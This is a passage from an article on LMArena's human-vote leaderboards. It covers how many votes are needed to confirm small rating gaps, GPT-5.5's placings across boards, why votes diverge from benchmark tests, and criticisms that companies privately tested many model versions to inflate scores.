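| 1 | 50.14% | about 460,000 |
| 5 | 50.7% | about 19,000 |
| 10 | 51.4% | about 4,600 |
| 50 | 57.1% | about 190 |

Even 460,000 votes might not be enough to confirm a one-point lead. If the true lead were exactly one point, the measured lead would fall within the margin of error about half the time. Ties slightly reduce the number of votes needed, because each counts as half a win for both models, so results vary less than if every vote were a win or a loss.

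This is only a rough guide to Arena's boards, because any two models meet each other in a small share of their votes. Votes against other models also help to compare the two, but less efficiently, since each model's rating then has its own error. If the two never met and we knew their opponents' strengths exactly, each would need about 930,000 votes, for a total four times as large as if they had met only each other. MUFG's *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026) put the votes behind Arena's whole ranking at just over 3.5 million in April, so settling one point between two models could take more than half as many votes as Arena had collected for all of them.

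Since July 2025, Arena has given less weight to frequent match-ups so that the most heavily tested models don't dominate the result. Arena acknowledged that this widens the confidence intervals and produces more ties.

A one-point lead reveals little about which model voters prefer, as two versions of Claude Opus 4.6 show. In an early text ranking copied in CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena*, the version that reasons before answering had 1,502 points and the plain version had 1,501. Each score had an interval of 6 points either way, so the margin on the gap was about 8.5 points. By the first week of September, each version had more than 70,000 votes, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly summary of Arena's boards. The reasoning version, apparently the one now listed as "high", led by 7 points with a margin of 5. Voters probably did prefer it, but the earlier one-point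 lead was too small to establish that.

### Where did voters place GPT-5.5?

Arena added GPT-5.5 at high effort to six boards on 27 April and GPT-5.5 Instant to three in early May. These are their documented placings:

| Board | Version | Date in 2026 | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | High | 27 April | 7th |
| Code Arena WebDev (building websites) | High | 27 April | 9th |
| Search | High | soon after release | 2nd |
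| Text | Instant | May | 18th |
| Vision (questions about images) | Instant | May | 11th |
| Documents | Instant | May | 24th |
| Coding questions | High | early September | 28th |

GPT-5.4 at high effort ranked sixth in text on 8 April, one place higher than GPT-5.5 did later. Claude Opus 4.7 and Meta's Muse Spark both joined the text board after 8 April, and new rivals can lower a model's rank even if the model is no worse, so the difference in rank doesn't mean voters preferred GPT-5.4.

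On the website board, GPT-5.5 scored about 50 points higher than GPT-5.4, so it should win about 57% of votes between the two. This is a much clearer improvement than its gain of less than one percentage point on SWE-Bench Pro, though building a new web page is a different task from repairing an existing program. Claude models still held the top places on the website board.

On 12 May the site ranked the five leading companies by their best text model. OpenAI was fourth, behind Anthropic, Google and Meta and ahead of xAI. LMArena's *The top 5 labs in Text Arena rankings by category* described GPT-5.5 as one of the most balanced models, with especially strong results in mathematics and on expert questions. GPT-5.5 ranked above Gemini 3.1 Pro on the expert questions, although Gemini was ahead overall.

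GPT-5.5 Instant placed well below the high-effort version in text, even though OpenAI had promoted its warmer and more natural tone, which might be expected to win votes. It did better in longer conversations, where it was fifth, according to LMArena's *GPT-5.5 Instant by @OpenAI is in ChatGPT and has landed on Arena*. It was also fifth on questions about the life, physical and social sciences. On documents, it was only level with GPT-5.2, a model from the previous December.

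### Why did votes and tests disagree?

Voters ranked GPT-5.5 seventh, but it led the Intelligence Index (Artificial Analysis, 2026). *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* explained that the rankings differed because tests measure what a model can accomplish, while votes reflect what it is like to work with.

The effort setting can't explain much of the disagreement. Artificial Analysis used xhigh for its headline result and Arena used high, but GPT-5.5 scored only one point lower on Artificial Analysis's index at high than at xhigh.

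The requests people make on Arena are a better explanation. Only 5.5% qualify for its expert category, which is based on how specific a request is and how deep the reasoning it needs. About a third meet a looser standard of difficulty. Many of the others are ordinary requests that any leading model can handle, so GPT-5.5's extra ability gives it little advantage, and voters choose between two adequate answers on other grounds. GPT-5.5's stronger results in mathematics and on expert requests fit this explanation.

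GPT-5.5 may also have lost votes because it takes prompts literally, and visitors to a voting site have little reason to write them carefully. Arena's published rankings don't show whether this happened.

Voters may also respond to an answer's style. A long answer with headings and bullet points can look more thorough than a short one that is equally correct. Arena tries to correct for this by adding style terms to the Bradley–Terry fit. If longer answers tend to win no matter which model wrote them, the fit attributes some of those wins to length rather than to the model.

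The correction may take away credit a model deserved, because a longer answer sometimes wins by containing more useful information. It also works only for things a computer can count, such as length and formatting, and charm is much harder to count.

In August 2025 Arena found that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, so it returned the search board to a plain Bradley–Terry fit, without the usual style correction, while it studied the problem. If that was still the default in April, GPT-5.5's best placing, second, came on a board that didn't correct for style. That could be a coincidence, but it is a reason to treat the result with caution.

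GPT-5.5's frequent guessing doesn't explain why Claude was ahead, since voters are less likely than the AA-Omniscience test to catch a confident mistake.

Seventh place on LMArena matters when choosing a model for a public chatbot, because customers will react to its answers much as Arena's voters do. The office-work tests are more relevant if the model will be filling in spreadsheets, since nobody will be reading its prose.

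### Could companies game the votes?

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, published by Singh, Nan and colleagues in April 2025, is the best-known criticism of LMArena. It found that a few large companies could privately test several versions of a model on the site, then publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

This practice can raise a score by luck alone. Suppose a company tests two equally good versions, and each score has an interval of 10 points either way, which is typical after about 4,000 votes. On average, the higher score will be about 3 points too high, which is enough to create a one-point lead by chance. With 27 equally good versions, the highest score will be about 10 points too high on average.

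The paper's other main complaint was that access to data was unequal. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site's comparisons, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third. A company can use this data to train its models on the kinds of requests that voters make. In one experiment, training on Arena data improved a model's results by up to 112% on an automated test that resembles Arena but uses an AI model as judge. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many votes a company would gain.

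Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, so they had an interest in the outcome. That doesn't affect the arithmetic of choosing the best of many scores.

LMArena replied that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public for more than a year and that all companies could submit models. It disputed some of the paper's figures, including those on open-weight models. It also argued that a model keeps collecting votes after its release, so a lucky early score doesn't last.

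The last argument is correct about luck. But a company that tests many versions can also find the one voters actually prefer, and new votes won't remove that advantage. LMArena considered this a legitimate use of the site because it helps companies learn what people like. I think that is fair if the company then releases the version people voted for.

Meta submitted an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick to LMArena that was tuned for conversation, and it reached second place. The downloadable version later placed 32nd. LMArena said Meta's interpretation of the leaderboard's policy did not match what it expected from companies, and it updated its rules.

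The site has changed its methods several times since then. In September 2025 it introduced a "preliminary" label for models that companies had tested anonymously before release. The label stays until the public version has enough new votes. It warns readers that a score may be lucky, but it doesn't show how many other versions the company tried. The weighting introduced in July 2025 reduces the influence of frequently shown models on the scores, but it doesn't give their smaller rivals any more data.

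On 12 May 2026, while GPT-5.5 was on the leaderboards, Arena also began counting votes from ordinary one-model chats that it had turned into comparisons between two models. It had been converting 10% of these chats since March. The votes tend to come from longer and harder requests, with more coding. Arena found that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been chatting with. It added terms to its score calculation to correct for both biases, and warned that scores could shift slightly as it added votes from previous months. Such a shift could easily erase or reverse a one-point lead even if the models didn't change.

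### GPT-5.5 after the summer

By early September GPT-5.5 at high effort was 28th on the board for coding questions, which IT之家 described as its first appearance in that ranking. Its ninth place was on a separate board for building websites, so the lower rank isn't evidence of a drop.

GPT-5.5's rank also makes it look worse than it was. It had 1,520 points, compared with 1,552 for Claude Opus 4.7 in first place. A 32-point gap means that Opus should win only about 55% of votes between them. The models in 26th and 30th place also had 1,520 points, so GPT-5.5's exact position in that group was close to arbitrary.

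In the last week of November, GPT-5.5 was not in the top ten for text or for website building, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). Its absence is unsurprising because OpenAI had already replaced it, but Claude Opus 4.7, which is a week older, was still tenth in text. No OpenAI model of any generation was in the text top ten, so the company's weakness with voters in ordinary chat had continued after GPT-5.5. Four of its newer models were in the top ten for website building.

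Two Claude models were also one point apart on the November text board. Claude Opus 4.6, from February, had 1,503 points, and Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newest flagship, had 1,502. The margin of error on that gap is about 8.5 points, so it's unclear which of them voters preferred. Fable 5.2 was first for building websites, but its 2-point lead over Claude Opus 5.5 was also effectively a tie. It was also first on Arena's board for agents, which measures how people behave while using a model, for example whether they download its files or have to correct it. It scored 27.4% (±3 points) there and Opus 5.5 came second with 19.1% (±2.1 points), a gap far too large to be due to chance.
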